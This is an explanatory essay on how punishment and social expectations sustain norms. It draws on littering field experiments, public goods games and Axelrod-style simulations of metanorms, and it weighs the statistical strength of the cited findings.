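# How punishment creates and sustains social norms: littering, cooperation experiments and lessons for artificial agents

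## Social norms, littering and the free-rider problem

A passenger who drops an empty coffee cup on a station platform saves a walk to the bin, but everyone else has to wait on a slightly dirtier platform. The other passengers could do the same, yet most people, most of the time, do not. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) reports an experiment in which drivers found handbills under their windscreen wipers in a clean parking garage with no bins. Only 11 percent of them threw the handbill on the floor.

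Part of the usual explanation for why people don't litter is that a social norm forbids it, and anyone who breaks the norm risks a frown, a remark or something worse from onlookers. Psychologists, economists, anthropologists and more recently computer scientists have studied how such responses sustain norms, why people respond this way, and when the responses do harm. Littering suits this research because it is easy to see and almost everyone disapproves of it. It is also expensive to clear up. Cialdini and colleagues cite a figure of $100 million a year for California alone in the late 1980s.

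### What makes a rule a social norm

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of violations. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016) calls these two beliefs empirical expectations, which concern what other people do, and normative expectations, which concern what other people think one ought to do. On her account, a rule is a social norm for someone who prefers to follow it on condition that they hold both beliefs.

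Psychologists draw a similar line with different words. A descriptive norm is what people in a setting do, or what an observer believes they do. An injunctive norm is what an observer believes people there approve or disapprove of. Usually the two point the same way, but on a platform covered in cups they come apart, since the ground suggests that everyone litters while the passengers may all dislike it. (Bicchieri reserves "descriptive norm" for patterns that people follow because others do, and she warns that her usage is unconventional.)

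One way to distinguish a norm from a habit or a convention is to ask what people would do if everyone around them behaved differently. Using an umbrella in the rain and brushing one's teeth are habits, because people would go on doing them whatever others did. Driving on the left is a convention, since drivers keep left because others do and would gladly change sides if the others changed. Sweden moved its traffic from left to right on 3 September 1967, and the switch went smoothly, presumably because drivers wanted to be on the same side as everyone else.

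Even if every other passenger carries their cup to the bin, that alone gives a selfish passenger no reason to do the same, because the platform will be nearly spotless either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that following a convention serves one's own immediate interest once others follow it, while following a social norm almost never does. People therefore need another motive to follow a norm, and the obvious candidate is other people's disapproval, though it need not be the only one. A passenger who would carry the cup through a filthy, empty station at midnight is acting on a personal moral rule, even if others who use the bin are following a norm.

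A law has an official wording and usually courts and officers to enforce it, while a norm can exist without these. Laws and norms can also conflict. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour where the unwritten rule is to drive at 75. The paper counts laws as one kind of norm, so the terminology is not settled. A station may well have a by-law against littering, but the norm could survive without it.

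### Why littering is a cooperation problem

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 passengers on a platform each have an empty cup. Carrying a cup to the bin takes 1 unit of effort, and each dropped cup makes every passenger, including the one who dropped it, worse off by 0.05 units. A passenger who drops a cup saves 1 and loses 0.05, a gain of 0.95. But the 100 passengers together lose 5 from the litter, so the group is 4 worse off overall. If all 100 drop their cups, each saves 1 and loses 5.

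In this example, the calculation is the same however many cups are already on the ground. That is an assumption, and the first cup on a clean platform may well bother people more than the hundredth. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) describe the general pattern, a social dilemma, in which selfish members of a group do better than its cooperative members, but cooperative groups do better than selfish ones.

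Economists study this dilemma in the laboratory with the public goods game. Each player keeps money or puts it in a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the payoff of player *i* as

payoff = y − g_i + a·Σg_j, where a < 1 < n·a

Here y is the amount each player starts with, g_i is the amount player *i* puts in the pool, and n is the number of players. Σg_j is the total of all contributions, including player *i*'s own. The marginal per capita return, a, is the amount each group member gets back from one unit put in the pool, no matter who put it there.

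If player *i* contributes one more token, the first part of the payoff, y − g_i, falls by 1 and the last part rises by a. The net change is −1 + a, which is negative because a is below 1. This change doesn't depend on the others' contributions, so a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

The group's total payoff is n·y + (n·a − 1)·Σg_j. Each token contributed to the pool raises this total by n·a − 1, which is positive because n·a is above 1, so the group earns most when everyone contributes everything.

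Fehr and Gächter put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens. For every token contributed to a shared pool, each member of the group received 0.4 tokens. If everyone keeps everything, each player earns 20. If everyone contributes everything, the pool holds 80 and each player earns 32. If three contribute everything and one keeps everything, the three earn 24 each and the fourth earns 44. The fourth player is free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing.

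The cup fits the same formula:

| Symbol | Fehr and Gächter's game | The platform |
|---|---|---|
| y | 20 tokens | the effort of one walk to the bin, worth 1 |
| g_i | 0 to 20 tokens | 1 for carrying the cup, 0 for dropping it |
| n | 4 players | 100 passengers |
| a | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| n·a | 1.6 | 5 |

The public good is the clean platform. Each passenger's payoff is 5 if everybody carries their cup and 1 if everybody drops it, but a lone litterer on a clean platform gets 5.95. Cooperation is in one way harder at the station than in the laboratory, because a passenger gets back only 5 percent of what they give up by carrying their cup, compared with 40 percent for a player who contributes in the game. But the group gains more from each contribution at the station, so it has more reason to want a norm.

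The sociologist James Coleman held that norms arise in such situations, where some of an act's effects fall on people other than the one acting. Many norms fit this account. In Bicchieri's example, somebody pays the first person in a ticket queue to be let in ahead of her. Everyone behind now waits one person longer, and they feel entitled to protest. If the buyer comes from the end of the queue and swaps places with the first person, nobody else loses anything, and onlookers may dislike the deal but usually feel they have no right to complain.

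The free-rider account does not explain every norm. Where child marriage is the norm, a family that waits to marry off a child faces blame, gossip and ostracism, even though waiting does no obvious harm to outsiders. Social pressure can therefore sustain harmful practices as well as keep a platform clean.

### What punishment changes

A sanction is any response that penalizes a violation or rewards compliance, from a frown to a fine. If a litterer is sanctioned with probability p, and the sanction has unpleasantness s, then dropping the cup stops being worthwhile once p × s exceeds 0.95. A scowl with s = 1 would be enough if it were certain, but a rare sanction has to be harsh. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm enforcement in the city*, staged violations in the Athens subway and found that passers-by punished littering in only 4 percent of cases. At that rate, and with the invented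 numbers above, a reprimand would have to be about 24 times as unpleasant as the walk to the bin.

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to their laboratory game, in which players saw what each group member had contributed and could assign punishment points to one another. Each point reduced the target's first-stage earnings by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

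Three punishment points cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, which is less than the 32 the free rider would have earned by contributing like the rest. If the three contributors assign one point each, the punishment costs each of them one token.

A contributor who has earned 24 and spends a token on punishment is left with 23, and gains nothing in return because the group will never meet again. A player who wants only money will therefore not punish. If everyone is selfish and knows that the others are too, free riders have nothing to fear, and the second stage should make no difference to contributions.

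Repeated meetings only partly solve this problem. When the same people meet again, punishment may raise later contributions, but the whole group shares that gain while the punisher alone bears the cost. If even one contributor doesn't punish, the free rider receives two punishment points instead of three, keeps 35.2, and again earns more than by contributing.

Punishing is thus itself a contribution to a public good. A person who follows the norm but leaves punishing violators to others is a second-order free rider. Mathew (2017), who studied the Turkana of Kenya, asks why people volunteer to punish when they can benefit from punishment without doing it themselves.

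The same question arises on the platform. Suppose that a passenger who speaks up loses 0.5 through awkwardness and risk, and that this prevents one future cup from being dropped. After subtracting the extra walk to the bin, the passengers as a group gain 4, far more than the 0.5 lost. But the passenger who spoke up gains only 0.05 from the cleaner platform. The reprimand would have to prevent more than ten cups for that passenger to gain overall, and someone passing through the station may not be there to benefit from even one.

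Fear of retaliation was the main reason for not punishing norm violators in Balafoutas and Nikiforakis's questionnaires. Retaliation does happen, and they mention a pensioner who was severely beaten after asking two teenagers to stop smoking in a Munich subway station.

The second-order problem looks milder than the first in one respect. Every passenger with a cup has to walk to the bin, but a reprimand is necessary only when somebody drops one, so a threat that works takes little effort to maintain. Somebody must still be willing to carry it out. One proposed answer is a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish violators. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, the same problem then recurs, because someone has to enforce the metanorm.

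In Fehr and Gächter's cooperation experiments, players paid to punish free riders even when they could expect no material return, and contributions were far higher with punishment than without it.

Fear of sanctions is probably not the only reason people don't drop their cups, since they often follow norms even when nobody could catch them. Bicchieri argues that an existing norm changes what people want. Someone who believes that others cooperate, and that they think one ought to, comes to prefer cooperating as well. The dilemma then becomes more like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because it is stable both when everyone carries their cup and when everyone drops it.

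If that is right, a reprimand may matter less for the discomfort it causes the litterer than for what bystanders learn from it. This idea is central to the theory of Leibo and colleagues, who define a sanction as any utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. In their account, a person can learn a norm just from hearing about someone else's scolding. A sanction as rare as the Athenian one could then affect behavior more than the expected penalty suggests.

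### Who punishes, and how

Peer punishment comes from other members of the group, such as a passenger who rebukes someone, and not from an authority, such as an inspector who issues a fine. Third-party punishment comes from someone the violation did not harm. In the public goods game, the punishers are usually victims. In the example above, each of the other three players lost 8 tokens because of the free rider's decision. On the platform, each witness loses only 0.05, so a stranger who speaks up is almost a third party.

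Altruistic punishment leaves the punisher materially worse off. The term describes payoffs, not motives, so it still applies when someone enjoys telling off a litterer.

Punishment can also be direct, such as confronting the violator or taking something from them, or indirect, such as withholding help, avoiding the violator or telling others about the violation. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off between the two. Confrontation can stop a violation on the spot, but it exposes the punisher to retaliation. Gossip and avoidance are safer because the offender need not be present, but they may take longer to change anything.

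They also depend on people knowing one another. A colleague who leaves dirty cups in the office kitchen risks their reputation, but passengers on a platform don't know the stranger who litters, so they can do little except confront the litterer or let it go. Unlike the passengers, Fehr and Gächter's players could take money directly from a free rider, who learned the total punishment but not who had assigned it.

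## Early studies of littering, from 1978: how people infer a norm from what they see

Strangers seldom rebuke a litterer, so someone on an unfamiliar platform usually has to infer the local norm from other evidence, most obviously whether there is litter on the floor. In the 1970s psychologists began testing whether people litter more where there is already litter, in experiments that involved no punishment.

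### Does litter cause littering?

In *Field and Laboratory Studies of Littering*, Krauss, Freedman and Whitcup (1978) watched 1,765 people at nine locations in the New York City area. Littering rates differed substantially from place to place and were higher where there was more litter on the ground. Men littered more than women, and young people more than old.

A correlation like this doesn't show that litter causes littering, because a place where many people litter will be dirty whatever their reason, which could be a lack of bins. Schultz, Bator and colleagues (2013), in *Littering in Context*, later found that people littered more both where bins were scarce and where litter was already present.

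Krauss and colleagues therefore brought 60 students into a laboratory, where they could vary the amount of litter. More litter led to more littering, and a further experiment with 35 students found the same. In a second field experiment, the researchers asked some people to sign a petition about clean streets, and those people littered less than others. Nobody had threatened them, so perhaps the request just made them think about littering.

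Not every early result fits this pattern. Crump, Nunes and Crossman (1977), in *The Effects of Litter on Littering Behavior in a Forest Environment*, cleaned a picnic site on two Fridays and scattered 60 pieces of litter around it on two others. Visitors left less new litter at the site when it was already littered. The researchers counted the pieces on the ground the next morning, so visitors may have dropped less or picked more up.

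### What people do and what they approve of

Litter might encourage littering for several reasons. People may simply copy one another, or they may think one more cup does little harm on a filthy floor. Cialdini and colleagues favoured a different explanation, that people infer the descriptive norm from litter, and designed their parking-garage experiment to tell these explanations apart.

They either cleaned the garage or covered its floor with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. As each of 139 hospital visitors came out of the lift, an accomplice walked towards them and either dropped a large handbill or just passed by. The visitors then found a similar handbill on their own windscreens. These are the percentages who threw it on the ground:

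| | Clean garage | Littered garage |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplice walked past | 14 | 32 |
| Accomplice dropped a handbill | 6 | 54 |

Visitors who saw the researchers' accomplice drop a handbill in a clean garage littered least of all. Cialdini and colleagues argue that the falling handbill made people look at the floor and notice that almost nobody litters there, while in the dirty garage it made them notice that many people do. Copying can't explain the result in the clean garage, and neither can the thought that one more piece does little harm, since the accomplice had already spoiled the floor.

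Litter on the floor clearly mattered more when the accomplice dropped a handbill, but neither the fall from 14 to 6 percent nor the rise from 32 to 54 percent was statistically significant by itself.

If people litter less because something draws their attention to how clean a place is, a single piece of litter there should work as well as the sight of someone littering. At an amusement park, Cialdini and colleagues gave handbills to 358 visitors who were about to walk down a path with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills already on it. On the clean path 18 percent littered, and with one handbill on the ground 10 percent did. The rate climbed to about 40 percent on the dirtiest paths. The drop from 18 to 10 percent could have been chance, so the researchers tried again with 484 residents of a women's dormitory and a more conspicuous object, the hollowed-out end of a watermelon. Among residents who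 found a flier in their mailbox, 10.7 percent littered when the floor was clean and 3.6 percent when the rind lay there alone, a statistically significant drop. When the rind lay among other rubbish, 26.7 percent littered.

The effect of a single piece of litter may still not be real. In *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct as tested by Cialdini*, Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) again found less littering in clean settings than in littered ones, but their results for a single piece of litter contradicted those of Cialdini and colleagues. The registered plan, *Replication of Cialdini et al., 1990, Study 3*, describes an online experiment, which is very different from holding an unwanted flier in a lobby without bins, but the watermelon rind result is still weak evidence on which to base a theory.

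The evidence on injunctive norms began with an accident during the garage study. On a windy day, the experimenters' litter blew against a wall and formed a line so neat that someone might have swept it there. On earlier days, most people who saw the accomplice drop a handbill in the littered garage had littered too, but that day almost nobody did.

Cialdini and colleagues tested this with 127 visitors, leaving the litter scattered for some and sweeping it into three large piles for others. When the accomplice dropped a handbill, 45 percent of visitors littered if the existing litter was scattered, but only 18 percent did if it was in piles. When the accomplice walked past without dropping anything, the rates were nearly the same, at 33 and 29 percent. Visitors could infer from the piles that people littered there and that somebody objected.

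Their last experiment had no litterer and instead varied the message on handbills left on 259 cars outside a library. Drivers dropped 10 percent of the handbills that asked them not to litter. The figure rose to 15 percent for a message about recycling, 18 percent for turning off lights, 22 percent for voting and 25 percent for visiting an art museum, which isn't a norm. Only the first and last figures differed significantly from each other, but the upward trend was reliable.

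Cialdini and colleagues argue that when the descriptive and injunctive norms conflict, as in a dirty garage, people follow whichever one is on their mind when they decide. If so, drawing attention to what people do should reduce littering only where the place is already clean, while drawing attention to what they approve of should reduce it anywhere. Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993), in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, found this pattern. A reminder of the injunctive norm reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, even when people had received the reminder somewhere else. In 2000, Cialdini and colleagues studied 552 adults and found that their behaviour followed the anti-littering norm only when something had directed their attention to it.

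The researchers couldn't ask people in the garage what they were thinking about, so they could only infer attention from behaviour. Cialdini and colleagues concede that a lone piece of litter might remind people of disapproval instead of showing them what others do. They also say that injunctive norms work through the promise of social sanctions. A driver may therefore keep the handbill because they expect disapproval, even in an experiment where nobody is punished for littering.

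### From litter to other violations

In 1982 James Q. Wilson and George Kelling proposed the broken windows theory, which holds that visible disorder leads to more disorder and to petty crime. This is a much broader claim than that litter leads to more litter. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) tested the theory in Groningen in *The Spreading of Disorder*. They arranged for passers-by to see or hear one rule being broken, and recorded whether the passers-by then broke another.

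| Violation that people noticed | What they could then do | Orderly setting | Disorderly setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a sign forbidding it | Litter a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a sign | Squeeze through a forbidden gap | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping carts left in a garage | Litter a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal firecrackers, heard but not seen | Litter a flyer | 52% | 80% |
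| Graffiti on a mailbox | Steal an envelope showing a €5 note | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a mailbox | Steal the same envelope | 13% | 25% |

A descriptive norm can't fully account for these results, because graffiti shows that people spray walls, not that they drop flyers. Keizer and colleagues suggest that people weigh a wish to behave appropriately against wishes for comfort and gain. Evidence that others have ignored a rule weakens the wish to behave appropriately, and the wishes for comfort and gain then prevail.

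*Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (Wicherts and Bakker, 2014) criticises these studies, prompted by the size of the effects. It argues that the orderly and disorderly conditions may have differed in other ways, and that the observers' expectations may have influenced what they recorded. Keizer and colleagues had no scoring protocol and did not show that two observers would agree. The critics also point to repeated testing and to people whose decisions were not independent, both of which make false positives more likely.

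The theft results look especially fragile. The percentages correspond to 9 thefts among 71 people at the clean mailbox and 18 among 72 at the littered one. The paper reports a chi-square of 3.545 and a P value of 0.047 for this comparison, but in a standard two-sided test the chi-square must reach 3.84 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The published P value presumably comes from a different version of the test.

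Later experiments support a smaller effect. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2014), in *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, repeated the littering and theft experiments in Munich with similar results, but found that disorder mattered only when little was at stake. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, ran 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. The effects were smaller than Keizer and colleagues had found, and they varied with the neighbourhood and the person. Researchers at Northeastern University (2019) concluded that neighbourhood disorder does not cause people to commit more crime.

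Keuschnigg and Wolbring also offer another explanation, based on punishment. People rarely know how likely they are to face a sanction for a minor offence, so they guess from what they can see. Rubbish on the ground suggests that nobody stopped the people who dropped it. Keizer and colleagues had rejected a version of this idea, arguing that Groningen's police tolerate littering but not theft, so people can't judge the risk of arrest for stealing from the presence of litter. That argument applies to the police, but it doesn't rule out that people were guessing how neighbours and passers-by would react.

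### Eyes and posters

Pictures of eyes can suggest that someone is watching when nobody is. Bateson, Callow and colleagues (2013), in *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social*, attached leaflets to bicycles at six racks on a university campus in Newcastle. Three racks had large signs with staring eyes, which the university had put up to deter bicycle thieves. The researchers wanted to know whether being watched makes people behave better or only makes them conform. If it only makes them conform, eyes above a littered floor should increase littering.

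They observed 620 cyclists and found no sign of that. Existing litter increased littering, but the images of eyes had no overall effect. A difference appeared only after the researchers split the data by the number of people nearby. When six or more people were around, there was less littering under the eyes. Earlier studies had found eyes most effective when few people were present, so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Bateson and colleagues tentatively suggest that the images make people think about their reputation, not about punishment for breaking a local norm.

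The measured littering rate also depends on what counts as littering. The Newcastle researchers classed 27 percent of the cyclists who removed the leaflet as litterers, but did not count those who left it on a window sill or another bicycle. Keizer and colleagues had counted a flyer hung on another bicycle as litter. Including everyone who left the leaflet somewhere nearby would raise the Newcastle figure to 39 percent.

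*Littering as a Function of Prior Litter and the Presence or Absence* (Reiter and Samuel, 1980) found that written signs reduced littering overall, and that a friendly "Pitch In" sign worked no better than a warning that littering was unlawful. But the effect varied with the day of observation, which Reiter and Samuel attributed to reactance, people's tendency to resist being told what to do.

In a much larger trial in Vienna, reported in *Implicit reminders of reputation and nature reduce littering more than explicit information*, Gangl, Walter and Van Lange (2022) randomly assigned 440 waste disposal areas in community housing to different posters or none. Areas with a poster showing the injunctive norm ended up with more litter than areas without posters. Information about cleaning costs had almost no effect. Littering fell by 4.7 percent over time in areas with posters of eyes or nature,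 but in a follow-up, *Nature Posters Enhance Subjective but not Objective Cleanness in Public Housing*, Gangl, Seifert and colleagues (2024) report that those areas had not differed from the control group in the first trial. In the new trial, nature posters also made no difference to measured cleanness. The researchers left out the eyes because children had found them frightening.

The norm poster result counts against the view that reminders of disapproval help everywhere. One possible reason is reactance, or resistance to being told what to do. Another is that people who see a notice about litter in a fairly clean room may infer that their neighbours have been littering, so they learn what others do from a message about what people ought to do. The Vienna trial did not test either explanation, and a message backed by a penalty might work differently.

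### Who keeps the floor clean?

People seem to infer norms from their surroundings even when nobody is punishing anyone, but inferring a norm from a clean floor isn't enough to keep the floor clean. Studies have found an effect of existing litter on littering in garages, dormitories and bicycle racks, though its size varies and the forest picnickers are an exception.

Suppose everyone on a path carries a handbill and litters at the rates Cialdini and colleagues measured in the amusement park. On a clean path 18 percent litter, so the first handbill is dropped after five or six people on average. With one handbill on the ground the rate falls to 10 percent, so the second follows after about ten more people. From then on the rate rises as litter accumulates, and the path fills up. In the experiment, an accomplice kept the amount of litter constant by removing each new handbill. Most places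 have bins and fewer handbills, so litter would build up more slowly there, but it would still build up if nobody cleaned.

Cialdini and colleagues therefore recommend frequent and thorough litter collection. That works where someone pays for it, but it doesn't explain how a group without cleaners could get a clean floor, or why its members would keep it clean. Similarly, swept piles discourage littering only among people who already understand that sweeping means somebody minds litter, and the researchers assumed that understanding without explaining it.

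## Models of norms kept up by punishment, from 1986

A group without cleaners might keep its floor clean by punishing anyone who drops litter, but somebody has to do the punishing. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to test whether such an arrangement could last. He defined a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. This leaves out the expectations in Bicchieri's definition, but behaviour alone is much easier to simulate.

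### Axelrod's norms game

Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's game in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, which describes 20 players, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. Both levels run from 0 to 7, and the computer divides them by 7 to get a number between 0 and 1.

1. A player gets a chance to defect and learns S, the probability that any given one of the others would see it. The computer draws a new S between 0 and 1 each time.
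2. The player defects if their boldness is greater than S. Defecting earns 3 points and costs each of the other 19 players 1 point. Cooperating changes nobody's score.
3. Everyone who sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to their own vengefulness. The defector loses 9 points for each punishment, and each punisher pays 2.
4. After all the players have had four chances to defect, a new generation replaces them. Players at least one standard deviation above the average score leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. The computer then brings the population back to 20, and occasional random mutations change the copies' traits.

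The players don't reason about any of this. A trait spreads because players who have it score well, which could represent people imitating whoever seems to be doing best.

Suppose S is 0.5 and the other 19 players all have vengefulness V. A defector gains 3 points but can expect to lose 19 × 0.5 × V × 9 = 85.5V points to punishment, so defecting brings an expected net loss once V exceeds 3/85.5, or about 0.035. Five players at the lowest vengefulness above zero would be enough to make the expected result a loss, even if the other 14 never punished. When defections are harder to see, the other players must be more vengeful, and at S = 0.05 the threshold for V is 0.35.

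Selection depends on a player's score relative to the others, which shifts the threshold slightly. A defector gains 3 points and takes 1 from each rival, so it leads each of them by 4 before any punishment. Punishment lowers the defector's expected score by 171SV, but punishing also lowers each rival's by 2SV. The defector's expected lead is therefore 4 − 169SV, which at S = 0.5 falls to zero when V reaches about 0.047.

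So a little vengefulness has a large effect, but it doesn't last in the population. If the other 19 players all defect at S = 0.5, a player with full vengefulness sees 9.5 defections per round on average and loses 19 points by punishing them. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher, but it lowers the average score of the punisher's 19 rivals by less than half a point. Less vengeful players therefore tend to leave more copies. Once vengefulness has fallen far enough, bold players do best and the norm collapses.

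Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galán and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that the norm did usually collapse.

### The metanorm and its replication

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which players can also punish second-order free riders, who leave the punishing to others. When a player sees a defection and doesn't punish it, each of the 18 players besides that player and the defector has the same probability S of noticing. Those who notice punish the player with a probability equal to their own vengefulness, again taking away 9 points and losing 2 themselves.

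With S at 0.5 and everyone's vengefulness at only 0.1, a player who ignores a defection loses an average of 18 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 9 = 8.1 points. A player who punishes the defector loses only 2, so punishing is now the better choice. In all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, cooperation became established within 100 generations. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

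Galán and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations. But when they let the simulation continue, the norm usually collapsed. Favourable starting conditions can't prevent this in the long run. *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that mutation can turn any population into any other in a single step, so the share of time the model eventually spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began.

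The norm's success leads to its collapse. When almost everyone is vengeful, boldness falls so low that players defect only when S, the chance of being seen, is very small. But a player who sees such a defection and ignores it is also unlikely to be seen. When S is below 1/81, a player loses less by ignoring a defection than by punishing it, even if all the others are fully vengeful. Forgiving players then gain an advantage, vengefulness declines, and boldness eventually becomes advantageous again.

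Several small changes to the model also altered the result:

| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, 100 generations | Established in almost all runs |
| Axelrod's settings, up to a million generations | Collapsed in most runs |
| Mutation rate cut from 1 to 0.1 percent | Collapsed much sooner |
| Penalty for not punishing, and the cost of imposing it, cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
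| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs | Collapsed quickly and almost always |

The same reasoning explains why a larger temptation, surprisingly, keeps the population vengeful. It makes violations worth attempting even when they are easier to see, so players who don't punish violations get caught more often. The mutation rate matters because everyone scores the same when nobody defects, so vengefulness can drift down by chance. Frequent mutations produce defections that interrupt the drift.

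The norm fails even in the short run when penalties are milder and more realistic than Axelrod's, and this result should worry a defender of metanorms most. In Axelrod's version, a player can gain 3 points per round by defecting but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galán and Izquierdo quote the sociologists Yamagishi and Takahashi, who observed that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it.

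Galán and Izquierdo argue that the model doesn't specify how long a generation is in real time, so the collapse can't be discounted just because it takes many thousands of generations, even if most groups would be happy with a norm that lasted for hundreds. They add that we hardly need a model to learn that a metanorm can delay a collapse.

Axelrod also used a single trait for both kinds of punishment, so anyone who punished defectors was equally ready to punish bystanders. Galán and Izquierdo suspect that the norm could not last without this link, because players would do better by following the norm and leaving its enforcement to others. But *The evolution of metanorms*, a 2009 replication that generally supported Axelrod's results, separated the two tendencies and found no need to link them.

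### Why punishment can sustain "anything else"

In a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modeled people who follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. Once such people are common, an individual does best by doing the same, whatever the rule is.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, use a simpler model that makes the reason easy to see. Following the rule costs C. Each punishment takes ρ from its target and costs the punisher φ. The group has N members, of whom a share d break the rule, a share p₁ punish rule-breakers and a share p₂ punish those who don't punish rule-breakers. Leaving out a small correction for mistakes, the conditions are:

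following the rule pays if N·p₁·ρ > C

punishing rule-breakers pays if p₂·ρ > φ·d

In the first condition, a rule-breaker loses ρ to each of N·p₁ punishers, and this total must be greater than the loss from complying. In the second, someone who doesn't punish loses ρ to each of N·p₂ people, while someone who does loses φ for each of N·d rule-breakers. Both of these losses are proportional to N, so N cancels when they are compared.

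Suppose a group has 20 members, with C = 5, ρ = 1 and φ = 0.5. If everyone punishes, a member who breaks the rule gains 5 but loses about 20 from being punished. If one member in 20 breaks the rule, members do better by punishing as long as p₂ is above 2.5 percent. That threshold is low because there are few rule-breakers to punish.

Neither condition includes the rule's benefit to the group, because in this model everyone receives an equal share of that benefit whether or not they follow the rule. The calculation would be the same for a useless or even harmful rule that was equally hard to follow. Punishment could therefore help explain how a norm such as child marriage persists without any obvious benefit to the people who enforce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Is there a definitive intro to punishing non-punishers*, warns for this reason against thinking less of someone merely because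 they refuse to condemn a person or an idea.

The model explains much less about how a norm begins. When hardly anyone punishes, p₁ is close to zero and people do better by breaking the rule. In the group of 20, a lone enforcer would lose 9.5 by punishing the other 19 and another 5 by following the rule, and would gain nothing. A population in which nobody follows or enforces the rule is therefore stable too. The two conditions also don't favour the useful norm over the useless one.

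The account of stability is also incomplete, as it is for any metanorm, because p₂ itself needs enforcers. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic of an endless chain of punishers but doubt that people behave that way.

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd's own proposal is that a little conformity can end the chain. They assume that people learn partly by copying whoever is doing well and partly by copying whatever most people do. If p is the share of people with some habit, such as punishing litterers, its change from one round of learning to the next is

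Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)·β·Δb + α(2p − 1)]

Δb is the difference in payoff between having the habit and not having it, and β scales that difference to lie between −1 and 1. α is the weight on conformity. The last term is positive when more than half the population has the habit, so conformity makes common habits more common and rare ones rarer. Henrich and Boyd assume α is below 0.5, because otherwise no new practice could spread, however useful.

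Conformity that weak can't sustain cooperation by itself, because cooperating lowers a person's payoff by the full amount every time. But if nearly everyone cooperates, punishers rarely need to punish and earn almost as much as people who never do, so a slight tendency to follow the majority can make up the difference. The strength of conformity needed, α, is roughly e·φ/ρ, where e is the rate at which people who mean to cooperate fail to do so by mistake. If e is 1 percent and φ is half of ρ, α only needs to be about 0.005.

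Adding another level of punishment lowers the required α further, because punishment at that level is needed only when one person slips up and another fails to punish the slip. Each added level multiplies the required α by about N·e, which is 0.2 in a group of 20, so two levels require an α of 0.001 and three require 0.0002. Conformity stabilises punishment at the last level, which makes it advantageous to punish at the level below, and so on down to cooperation.

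Conformity can also make up for punishment that is too weak. If the expected punishment equals 90 percent of the cost of following the rule, cooperation is stable when α, the weight of conformity, is above about 0.09. If it equals only half the cost, α must be above a third. Henrich and Boyd suggest this might explain why Americans pay more tax than their fear of penalties would justify, and why people vote. It might also apply to the Athens subway, where passers-by seldom punished littering, although Henrich and Boyd expect α to be far below a third.

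But conformity stabilises whatever is common. It would preserve a dirty platform as readily as a clean one, and Henrich and Boyd admit that they still need some other reason for groups to end up cooperating. The model also lets people copy the majority's habit of punishing non-punishers, but in a well-behaved group almost nobody has occasion to do it, so it's hard to see how a newcomer would learn what the majority does.

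### Competition between groups

If some groups settle on cooperation and others don't, competition between them could favour the cooperative groups. Henrich and Boyd describe several ways this could happen. A cooperative group produces more, so it can support a larger population or a stronger army. Its members are also better off, so people in neighbouring groups may copy them, which would spread cooperation without anyone dying or being conquered.

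In *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson argue that punishment is much less vulnerable than cooperation to the usual objection to explanations of this kind, which is that a free rider inside a cooperative group always does better than its other members. Carrying a cup to the bin always takes the same effort, but a passenger who rebukes every litterer, losing 0.5 each time, loses 25 when there are 50 of them, 0.5 when there is one and nothing when there are none.

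When litterers are rare, then, punishers do almost as well as passengers who carry their own cups and say nothing. A modest advantage for groups that contain punishers can outweigh that small difference. It would less easily outweigh the disadvantage of cooperating instead of littering, which does not shrink as litterers become rare.

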